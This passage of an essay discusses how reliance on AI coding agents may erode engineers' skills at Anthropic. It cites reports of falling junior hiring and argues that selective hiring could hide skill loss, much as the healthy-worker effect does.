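Anthropic's staff were already describing the risk of losing their skills in 2025, and TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* quotes a more recent warning from an Anthropic engineer. But nobody has published a measurement of how much skill the staff have lost. Similarly, people knew that X-rays were hurting operators decades before anyone measured the excess of leukaemia among them.

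The slowest effect may come from companies hiring fewer juniors. Inc. Russia reports that the junior share of new technical staff at Anthropic has fallen from 27 per cent to 9 per cent since early 2025. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as juniors, and *Vibe Coding* estimates that firms which stop hiring juniors would run out of senior developers in five to ten years. By then the loss could be hard to measure even at Anthropic, where hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy, according to Wilmers and colleagues. New employees may therefore be better at supervising agents than the people they are compared with. As with the healthy-worker effect, careful hiring could make the staff look skilled even if the work were eroding their skills.
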